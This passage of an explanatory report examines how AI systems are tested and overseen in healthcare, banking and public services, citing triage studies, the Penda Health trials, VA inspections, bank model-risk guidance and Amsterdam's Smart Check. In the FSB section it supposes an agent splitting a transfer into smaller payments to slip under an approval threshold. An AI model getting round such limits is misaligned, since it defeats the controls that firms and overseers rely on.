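Independent tests can take less than 16 months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, on 7 January 2026. Less than seven weeks later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which reported results from 960 responses. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood results. Each version had 16 variants that changed the patient's race or sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to pick one of four levels of urgency.

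In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. The 64 responses covered only two emergencies, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The chatbot gave this advice in 28 of 32 responses about the asthma attack and 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. In an additional test on stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it got all 128 responses right.

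Pooling the two tests gives a failure rate of 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% measures how often the chatbot fails in real emergencies, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it. The 16 variants of each case are also far from independent.

The chatbot's explanations are more informative than the rate. In the asthma case, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system recognises classic emergencies but misses those where the danger lies in how the illness is developing. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that exam-style benchmarks are badly suited to finding such failures. They expose answers that are obviously wrong given a complete description, but in triage the dangerous answer is a plausible one that ends the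 assessment before anyone has ruled out the worst possibility.

The researchers found another failure only because they varied a detail that should not have mattered. In one case, a patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a suicide helpline appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results.

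The chatbot also erred on the side of too much care. It told 65% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. When friends or family played down the symptoms in borderline cases, its advice changed in 13% of responses instead of 3%, but nearly all of that advice remained medically acceptable. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, although their sample was too small to rule one out.

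The chatbot might do better with real users, who aren't limited to a single-letter answer. They get several paragraphs, often with a warning about when to seek help sooner, and can ask follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that better performance is unlikely because real users also give less complete information than a doctor's written description. The Oxford study supports their argument, but only a study with real users could settle the matter. The test also assessed the product at only one point in time, and its developer can update it at any time.

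Other tests of general chatbots have had better results. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases (8%), compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. With so few cases, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be between about 2% and 19%. The study did not test ChatGPT Health, so it can't show whether OpenAI has corrected the asthma error.

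*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the rule-based symptom checker of NHS 111, Britain's health advice service. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to an emergency department, while the symptom checker missed one, a sudden rise in pressure in the eye. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, but the comparison also shows that the existing service makes mistakes.

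### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

The strongest favourable evidence comes from AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians at Penda Health's 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. AI Consult sends the officer's notes to a general language model and returns comments on them. Researchers have studied the tool at four stages, which lets readers compare different kinds of evidence on nearly the same product.

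In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask for comments. Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians then reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 67 cases. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed.

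Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two audits. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by Penda's standard, the probability of finding none in a random sample of 100 would have been less than 1 in 1,000. The quality team probably applied a more lenient standard, although another difference is that the later audit covered only the most detailed type of response. If only the concerns the panel considered major are counted (2.5%), the probability of finding none rises to about 8%. A hospital that reads "no unsafe outputs" in an audit therefore needs to know what the reviewers counted as unsafe.

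The audit also found safety concerns unrelated to AI in the clinicians' own first notes. These appeared in 547 of the 1,469 cases, and the tool reduced or removed the risk in 118 of the 547. By a simple count, the tool reduced or removed more risks than it introduced, but that count gives minor and fatal risks equal weight.

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. It shows green when it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a serious concern the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. For 5,666 of those visits, 108 physicians rated the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

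Clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%), or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error (κ of 0.22 to 0.29). But they didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreement was more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

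A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so the same care could look better on paper. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study, supplied several of its authors and selected the raters.

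Korom and colleagues repeated the ratings with AI graders. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but its ratings showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. A researcher who used only the AI grader would have reported a benefit about 70% larger, even if they had first checked that the grader agreed with experts.

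Penda's staff also found a fault that testing before release had missed. When they watched clinicians at work in the first month, they saw that heavy use had slowed the tool and its advice often came too late. Measured treatment errors fell by only 4% that month, too little to distinguish from zero. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and managers coached clinicians who ignored alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed near 40% among clinicians without access, whose notes Penda also ran through the tool without showing them the alerts.

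### What the randomised trial added

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test of patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

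Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish that the tool prevented treatment failures. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and only 401 to the group without it.

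Clinicians' notes did improve in the trial, where reviewers of 2,000 visits found that clinicians with the tool had 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Better plans may do little for illnesses that mostly clear up anyway, or the trial may have been too small to detect the benefit. Detecting a drop in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% would require about 10,800 patients in each group, by the formula used earlier for a fall in accuracy. That is more than twice as many as the trial had. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely and a small one possible. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

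Rare harm is just as hard to rule out. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. By the rule of three, finding no such harm in about 4,700 patients is compatible with serious harm to up to 6 in every 10,000. Penda receives about 400,000 visits a year, so that limit would mean roughly 250 patients harmed annually. The true number may well be zero, and even 250 would have to be weighed against any harm that the tool prevents.

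Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in the rest, and the experts considered the clinicians' choice unjustified in 72% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, clinicians presumably erred more often by using it too little than by trusting it too much. Human oversight can therefore fail in ways other than automation bias.

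A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her recognise a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Such a case could matter greatly to one family without changing the trial's average.

The trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, according to the same report. The results appeared in June 2026, almost a year after the last patient enrolled. Penda designed the tool to switch easily to another model, but the trial's benefits and safety record would not automatically carry over to the new one.

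### What device rules cover

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical AI products as devices. Most of these reach the market through clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers can often show this without a new trial in patients.

A maker that expects to update its product can also submit a plan stating which changes it will make and which tests each must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new review. This is one way to keep test results current for products that change often, although the maker runs the tests itself.

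After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and the manufacturer must also report certain malfunctions. These reports depend on someone suspecting the device, which is unlikely if software overlooks a tumour and a doctor finds it a year later. In 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including changes over time, known as drift.

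Epic's sepsis tool is the best-known example of a local check contradicting a vendor's figures. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan exposed its failures by comparing its predictions with what had happened to patients in their own hospital. This required no new method, only the predictions and diagnoses the hospital already had and researchers with time to compare them. Many smaller hospitals lack such researchers.

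Much of the software that hospitals and patients now use falls outside the medical device rules. US law exempts administrative software, many wellness products, and some tools that advise professionals, provided the professional can review the basis for the advice. Whether the rules apply also depends on the purpose the maker gives for the product. A general chatbot sold as an office assistant is not normally a medical device, even if a doctor uses it to summarise a patient's history.

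Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that consumer health chatbots act as triage tools for millions of people despite their disclaimers, and that they may warrant safety tests before release similar to those for medical devices. But such tests could delay a service for people who have no doctor to ask. At a minimum, Ramaswamy and colleagues want outside evidence that a chatbot handles emergencies safely before it becomes widely available.

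### Veterans' hospitals and the missing reports

Where device rules do not apply, hospitals have to rely on their own monitoring. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics nationwide, gives staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that they may use with patient information. In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General warned of a potential risk to patients in a memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The VA's health service had no "formal mechanism to identify, track, or resolve risks" from such tools, according to a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *VHA's AI Use Poses Potential Patient Safety Risk, OIG Says*.

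The VA Office of Inspector General published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June. The inspectors could not determine how many staff used the tools for clinical work because the VA had no way to measure this. But they found an internal application where staff shared their favourite instructions for the tools. Of the 135 instructions, 79 were clinical, and most of those were for drafting notes about patients.

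The VA was also testing a purpose-built product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", and so required testing before use, continuing monitoring and human oversight. It did not apply that label to the chat tools, although staff used them for much the same job. VA leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record. They cited a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%. If left uncorrected, 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment.

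VA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. This is weak evidence that the tools caused no harm, because the form had no category for AI, and a manager who records that a patient received the wrong drug may not know that a chat tool drafted the note. The VA's patient safety centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the form's list of causes, but had received no formal decision. The VA also could not identify notes written with AI, so it could not go back and check them.

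VA leaders took this approach because federal policy told agencies to remove needless barriers to AI. One leader described the aim as pushing risk management down to the lowest reasonable level. The inspectors pointed out that the same policy also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. After their warning, the patient safety centre gained a seat on the VA's AI assessment committee and planned to add an AI category to the form. The health service has also agreed to write rules for the clinical use of chat tools, covering tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards. The target date is April 2027, 15 months after the first warning, and staff were already using the tools when that warning came.

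Penda's managers, by contrast, could see AI Consult's inputs and outputs and what the clinician finally wrote, for more than 8,000 model calls a day, because the tool was part of the patient record. At the VA, a clinician could copy text from a separate chat window into the record without leaving a trace of its source. A new category on the reporting form will help staff who already suspect the AI tool, but to find errors that nobody suspects, the VA would also need to mark which notes clinicians wrote with the tools' help.

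## Finance: what model validation and supervision show

The VA could not tell which notes its staff had written with AI. By contrast, American supervisors have expected large banks since 2011 to keep a list of the models they use. That list is the first step in model risk management, the process banks use to check the calculations they rely on. The process is older and stricter than most AI testing, but it was developed for models that turn numbers into other numbers.

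### From inventory to review

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the routine in guidance known as SR 11-7. They warned of two dangers: a model can be wrong, and people can use a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit. Take a bank with a new credit score, a model that estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a personal loan. The bank would go through five steps:

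1. It enters the score in an inventory, with the score's owner, purpose, data and known weaknesses. A model missing from the inventory gets none of the later checks.
2. Validators who did not build the score examine its logic and data, and test it on past borrowers whom the builders left out. They need enough standing in the bank to reject it.
3. Once the score is in use, the bank compares its forecasts with what borrowers actually did, which is called backtesting.
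4. The bank limits how staff may use the score. It might let the score decide loans under $10,000 and leave larger ones to a loan officer until a year of results has come in.
5. The bank reviews the score at least once a year, and validates it again after any important change.

Model validation at banks already includes much of what critics ask of AI testing, such as a tester other than the builder and a new test after each change. But the validators work for the bank, so their independence depends on managers who may want the model approved.

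### Why backtesting suits a credit score

Suppose the score gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank then expects 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently of each other, chance will typically move that number by about

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14.

If 260 borrowers default, the excess is more than four times as large, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The validators would then ask whether the score was too optimistic from the start or whether a recession had pushed many borrowers into default at once.

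A bank can compare a credit model's forecasts with outcomes because each forecast is a number and the bank already records whether borrowers repay. Thousands of loans are also similar enough to pool, and the model stays the same long enough for the outcomes to arrive. But the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its default records won't show if the model wrongly rejects people with short credit histories, for example.

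Backtesting can also be weak when bad outcomes are rare. Banks that trade in markets estimate a daily loss that they should exceed on only one day in 100. Under a scheme that international regulators introduced in 1996, a bank stays in the green zone if its losses exceed the estimate on no more than four of 250 trading days. A sound model has about an 11% chance of missing the green zone through bad luck, while a model whose estimates are exceeded twice as often as they should be has a 44% chance of staying in it.

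### Why it suits a chatbot or agent badly

Suppose the same bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can repay her mortgage early without a fee. The right answer is in her contract, but nobody records it next to the conversation, and the fee may not appear on a statement for two years. By then the supplier may have replaced the model several times. The next customer asks about a lost card, so the bank can't simply pool the two answers as it pools loans. The size of the harm also depends on what the first customer would have done if the chatbot had answered correctly.

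An AI agent's actions can change the outcome needed to judge them. If an agent freezes an account it suspects of fraud and no fraud follows, it may have prevented a theft or inconvenienced an honest customer, and the outcome doesn't show which. A bank can still check some of an agent's work by comparing payments with instructions and refunds with later disputes. Backtesting requires a recorded right answer, and some tasks for new models have one.

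A bank could, for instance, backtest a language model that forecasts which companies will default. Tests on old data may overstate its accuracy, because a model trained on text up to 2025 may be reproducing reports of which companies failed in 2023 instead of forecasting the failures. This is another case of contamination, and the bank can avoid it by testing the model on events that happened after its training data end.

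At the Bank of England's roundtables, several participants said that traditional validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative AI and AI agents spread. If a bank samples conversations instead, it faces the same sample-size problem as the hospital that needed 2,200 letters from each period to detect a two-point fall in accuracy.

### What American regulators changed in 2026

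On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model risk guidance SR 11-7 with what the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls a risk-based approach. They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

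RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the new guidance keeps validation, monitoring, independent challenge and the oversight of suppliers. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is less strict than the earlier guidance. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* explains that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

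The largest change for AI oversight is that regulators' new model risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the guidance, which calls both "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other AI, such as a credit score built with machine learning, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

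The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that general expectations about risk management and governance still apply to the excluded models, including chatbots, and that the agencies plan to request information on how banks use them. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left these models out because no fixed framework could keep up with them. That argument is close to the British one for judging outcomes, and it may be right about fixed tests.

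The reason for the exclusion is less convincing for the rest of the routine. An inventory doesn't go out of date when a model improves, and neither does the rule that somebody other than the builder should test it. The exclusion can also apply to only part of a decision. If a language model summarises an applicant's bank statements and a credit score uses the summary, the guidance covers the score but, on its wording, not the language model. A careful bank will check both, but if a bank doesn't, an examiner has less guidance to cite.

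Britain has kept AI within its rules on model risk, known as SS1/23. The rules have been in force since May 2024, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has published observations on how firms using AI comply with them. Several roundtable participants called the rules pragmatic.

### What British firms report

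The best recent figures on practice come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the October survey with the FCA. It found agents at 80% of firms but broad autonomy at only 2%. Those figures, like most of the detailed results, come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments.

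| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms with AI policies, principles or standards for the whole firm | 94% |
| Firms with a central governance or model-risk forum | 84% |
| Firms relying on deep technical understanding of systems they built | 77% |
| Firms relying on deep technical understanding of bought-in systems | 24% |
| Firms relying on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material bought-in systems | 81% |

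Third parties supplied 53% of "highly material" systems, those that matter most to the firm. Many of the systems that firms depend on most are therefore the ones they understand least. Relying on a supplier's assurance can be reasonable if the supplier has tested the product on tasks like the bank's own. The bank still has to find out whether the supplier did this or tested only the underlying model.

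Firms also checked more before deployment than afterwards. Human approval, review before release and checks on suppliers were widespread, but ongoing monitoring, periodic review and tests for leaked data were significantly less common, according to Lewis Silkin. Finance has listed periodic review as a step for at least fifteen years, so this looks more like a failure to apply a known method than a lack of one. It may be partly because many of the systems are new and not yet due for their first review.

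The firms that took part in the survey may be keener on AI than those that didn't, and they reported on themselves. Two per cent of 105 firms is only two. Percentages of firms are also a poor guide to where the important systems are, because the ten largest users among the respondents accounted for 62% of all the highly material systems.

Estimates of AI agent use in finance vary greatly between surveys. In a poll by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial respondents reported active use, but 29% were only running pilots, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and 78 of their local companies in the summer of 2026, and found 30% using agents and 25% piloting them, HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports. The surveys covered different kinds of firm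 and may have defined "agent" differently, since the term could cover both a program that drafts an email and one that moves money.

IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. Of those surveyed, 18% had governance of AI models fully in operation, 19% monitored drift in real time and 42% had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses its limits. The software company SAS, which carried out the study with Microsoft and the research firm FT Longitude, sells risk-management products to banks and so had an interest in finding a gap. Real-time monitoring is also the wrong standard for a credit score whose outcomes take a year to be known. More troubling, 92% knew of at least one language model in their bank that was developed or run outside formal governance. Those banks have failed at the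 first of the five steps, and the later steps cannot make up for that.

### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

Much of this routine reappears in the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published as a draft in June. Four of its twelve practices concern the whole organisation, starting with its board's responsibility for deciding how much risk to take. Six follow a particular use of AI from its first risk assessment, through model selection, data, explainability, testing and monitoring, to human oversight. The last two cover cyber risk and suppliers.

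The practices are not binding. The FSB describes them as a menu, and expects a small firm with a low-risk chatbot to apply fewer of them than a global bank whose AI agents handle payments. It also wants each firm to scale its testing, monitoring and oversight to the importance and risk of the use. This is sensible, but it means each firm judges the risk that determines how closely it checks its own systems.

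The draft treated agents as a distinct challenge because they could stray from a firm's intentions before staff noticed. It suggested that people approve high-risk actions, such as transactions above a threshold, and that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" by adapting the controls they use for staff, Khaleej Times reported.

The final version, published on 15 October, dropped that idea. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now tells firms that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The FSB says more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses, and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

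The two changes belong together. An employee who needs a signature to send more than £10,000 usually understands that five payments of £9,000 to the same account defeat the purpose. An agent told to complete a transfer may split it into smaller payments simply because that works. The firm using the agent needs to require approval based on the total as well as on each payment, and to test whether the agent finds a way round both limits. The new wording is closer to Brunnermeier's warning about asymmetric understanding than to Hall's comparison with human delegation.

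The final report also warns that what an agent does can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). This widens what counts as an "important change" for a validator. Under the old routine, a bank revalidated a model when somebody altered it, but an agent that gains access to the payments system needs a new test even if its model is unchanged.

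The FSB's draft gives qualified support to using AI as a monitor. It recommends AI tools for managing cyber risk where appropriate, and warns that a firm without AI may be worse at catching fraud. It lists human oversight as a separate practice, so an AI monitor would supplement that oversight. A bank would still have to establish whether the monitor makes the same errors as the system it monitors.

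### What the FCA found, and what MPs made of it

The FCA's examples of October 2026 show where firms depart from this routine. Some had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a use of AI, according to the National Law Review. Others assumed, without checking, that customers would understand what an AI tool wrote. But one firm that had used AI to reword its replies to complaints tested the new wording on a sample of consumers before adopting it, and they found it clearer.

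The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms did not adapt their monitoring when their systems changed, and that some deployed automated customer services without enough testing. A better-run firm kept a live list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable, and its chatbot used the list to decide whom to refer to a human adviser. These examples show that the practices exist but not how common they are. The FCA is likely to expect more of a firm as its AI gains autonomy, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

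Some of the findings come from the FCA's AI Lab, which has two main testing schemes. Firms can experiment in its Supercharged Sandbox before a product is ready. In AI Live Testing, they try out a system in the real market with the regulator's support, which lets the FCA see problems before a product reaches all of a firm's customers. Legal 500 reports that applications to the lab and sandbox rose by about 50% in a year and included several pilots of agents that make payments. But firms volunteer for the schemes, so the FCA is least likely to see those that deploy systems before arranging supervision.

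In its January 2026 report, the Treasury Committee accused the regulators of waiting to see. It also concluded that they and the government were "not doing enough" about risks to consumers and the financial system, according to BLG's *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators' Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) defended the Bank by citing its simulations and its work with other countries' authorities on how agents might affect markets. The Treasury agreed with the committee that safe adoption of AI offered significant opportunities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

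Within ten months of the MPs' report, the regulators had published the practice examples and the survey, and the FCA had confirmed that firms must report significant near-misses. The MPs' criticism still applies to results, because a simulation protects people only if a bank or regulator changes a limit in response to it. The survey suggests that monitoring is the part firms do least, even though an outcomes-based approach depends on it.

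### What no single firm's tests can see

A bank can follow all five steps perfectly and still add to a risk that its own tests can't detect. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants who would have repaid. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one in 100,000 of these applicants will be refused everywhere. If all five use the same model with the same data, one in ten will be. Each lender's validators would find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

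The same reasoning applies to failures over time. If five lenders use separate systems, each with a 1% chance of breaking down in a given year, replacing them with a shared model that has the same failure rate creates a 1% chance that all five lenders' systems break down together.

Real firms lie somewhere between these extremes. According to Lewis Silkin, the British survey found that the three largest providers accounted for 54% of relationships with suppliers of models over the internet, and 79% of those with cloud and computing providers. Two banks that use the same model may give it different documents and instructions, which would make their errors less alike. Choosing different suppliers helps less than one might hope because models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found.

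The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record similar concerns among experts from industry and elsewhere who advise the Bank and the FCA. Members said that suppliers often change their products at short notice and that firms have limited control over this. They also thought that speed, autonomy and shared weak points could cause failures at several firms at once, even where the underlying models differ. One remedy they discussed was a circuit breaker, a preset condition that stops the system. The minutes report members' opinions and do not count such failures.

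If several banks set their circuit breakers at the same threshold, they may all switch off the same model within minutes, and each will need another way to serve its customers. The FCA expects firms to keep such fallbacks and to know when they rely on a single model. Yet many firms in the survey described their cloud providers as critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

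*The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, predicts that risk will shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the system as firms and consumers delegate more to AI. Only an authority that can compare firms can see that shift. The FSB warned in 2024 that limited data on the use of AI made such vulnerabilities hard to monitor. Supervisors would need a sector-wide inventory of which model version each firm uses for each important decision. The Bank's survey collects some of this information, but only every two years, and a supplier can change the model behind a dozen banks' products overnight.

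## Public services: what deployments and audits show

A bank that wrongly refuses good borrowers may notice when they go to a competitor, but a welfare office gets no such warning because claimants have nowhere else to apply. Officials also often disagree about what the correct decision is, and many of their mistakes are discovered only when someone appeals.

### Decisions without an agreed answer

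Anyone with the payslips can check whether a household's income is below a limit, but deciding whether a claimant is fit for work requires judgement. Two experienced officials may reach different conclusions from the same file. An evaluator can count how often an AI system agrees with an official. But if officials agree with each other in only 80% of cases, a system that agrees with them 80% of the time may be as good as a colleague, or may be wrong in cases that any official would get right.

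Turobov (2025), in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, argues that standard benchmarks don't test political judgement. In his example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a member of a high-level political committee advising on the rules for compensating British victims of infected blood. It recommended sending the rules back for more work on timelines, budgets and administrative capacity, which Turobov considered outside the range of sensible political decisions. One question to a model that is now old shows little about models in general. Other readers might find the advice defensible, and there is no answer key to check it against.

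Turobov also points out that models trained on labels that describe a case, rather than labels that judge whether it breaks a rule, tend to find more violations than people do. A benefits office using such a model could accuse honest claimants.

### What appeals leave out

A successful appeal is good evidence that a decision was wrong, but successful appeals are not a random sample of wrong decisions. Claimants appeal only if they know about the decision, suspect a mistake and think the money is worth the effort, and they rarely appeal when the mistake is an overpayment.

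Suppose an agency makes 4,000 wrong decisions a year. One in ten people whom it wrongly refuses appeals and wins, compared with one in 50 of those it underpays. The agency then installs an AI system that halves the wrong refusals but doubles the underpayments:

| Type of error | Errors before | Successful appeals before | Errors after | Successful appeals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal | 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 100 |
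| Underpayment | 1,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Overpayment | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total | 4,000 | 220 | 4,000 | 140 |

Successful appeals fall by 36%, although the agency makes as many mistakes as before. A manager who tracked only appeals would wrongly credit the supplier with reducing mistakes.

Appeals can also fail to show which groups a system treats badly. Rotterdam once scored welfare recipients for fraud risk with an algorithm that discriminated against people with limited Dutch. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that people did not know whether they were on the list of suspects, or why. Those who spoke little Dutch would also have had the most trouble writing an appeal.

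An agency can get a fairer estimate by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the first decision. The staff would also need to interview the claimants, because a form that omits a deductible expense, as in the invented benefits example, looks correct.

Even when appeals reveal a fault, somebody has to act on it. The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, partly by using a risk model that included nationality, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people by averaging their income over the year, and continued for more than two years after tribunal members began rejecting them.

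### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a fraud-prevention model that would protect claimants' rights. Its algorithm, Smart Check, used 15 data points to select social assistance applications that seemed to need further investigation. An employee then checked the selected applications, according to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine" rather than a language model. This type of model largely adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so staff can see what raised a score.

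The city trained Smart Check on records of past applications and tested it for bias. One such test compares how often the model flags applicants who have done nothing wrong in different groups. Leaving nationality out of the data does not guarantee equal rates, because other details, such as housing or work history, may differ between nationalities.

The first version of Amsterdam's model unfairly targeted migrants and men, according to *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a newsletter article by the futurist Mark van Rijmenam. The city then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence and others less, and retrained the model. It then tried the new version on real applications.

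Some biases remained in this live pilot, including one against women, according to a project summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. According to Van Rijmenam's article, the bias reversed, and the model now targeted Dutch nationals and women. The city concluded that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective, and abandoned it. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in 2025. They had used a public records request to obtain several versions of the algorithm and data on how it scored real applicants, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

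A model can pass a fairness test and still be unfair in use for at least two reasons. First, reweighting corrects the pattern in old cases, but new applicants may differ. Second, the test may include too few people. Suppose a model wrongly flags 13% of honest women and 10% of honest men. With 500 of each in the test, chance alone typically moves the measured difference by about 2 points, so the test would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three. The city would need about 1,800 honest applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of finding it, and more to compare smaller groups such as women born abroad.

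Amsterdam's tests before launch found a real problem but did not predict how the corrected model would treat new applicants, which supports the critics' main premise. The pilot, however, succeeded as an evaluation because it was limited, the city compared the results with its aims, and officials were willing to cancel a project they had spent years on. That willingness may be the rarest of these conditions among public bodies that use AI on claimants.

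The pilot still exposed people who needed the money to the risk of an unjustified investigation. The city could have reduced that risk by running Smart Check silently first, scoring new applications without showing staff the scores. A silent run would have shown which applicants the model flagged, but not whether it was right about those nobody investigated.

Cancelling the model also does not make the remaining process fair. According to Amsterdam's register entry, the pilot would determine whether the new way of working was better for citizens. Answering that question requires testing the employees' own choices for the same biases.

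### GOV.UK Chat

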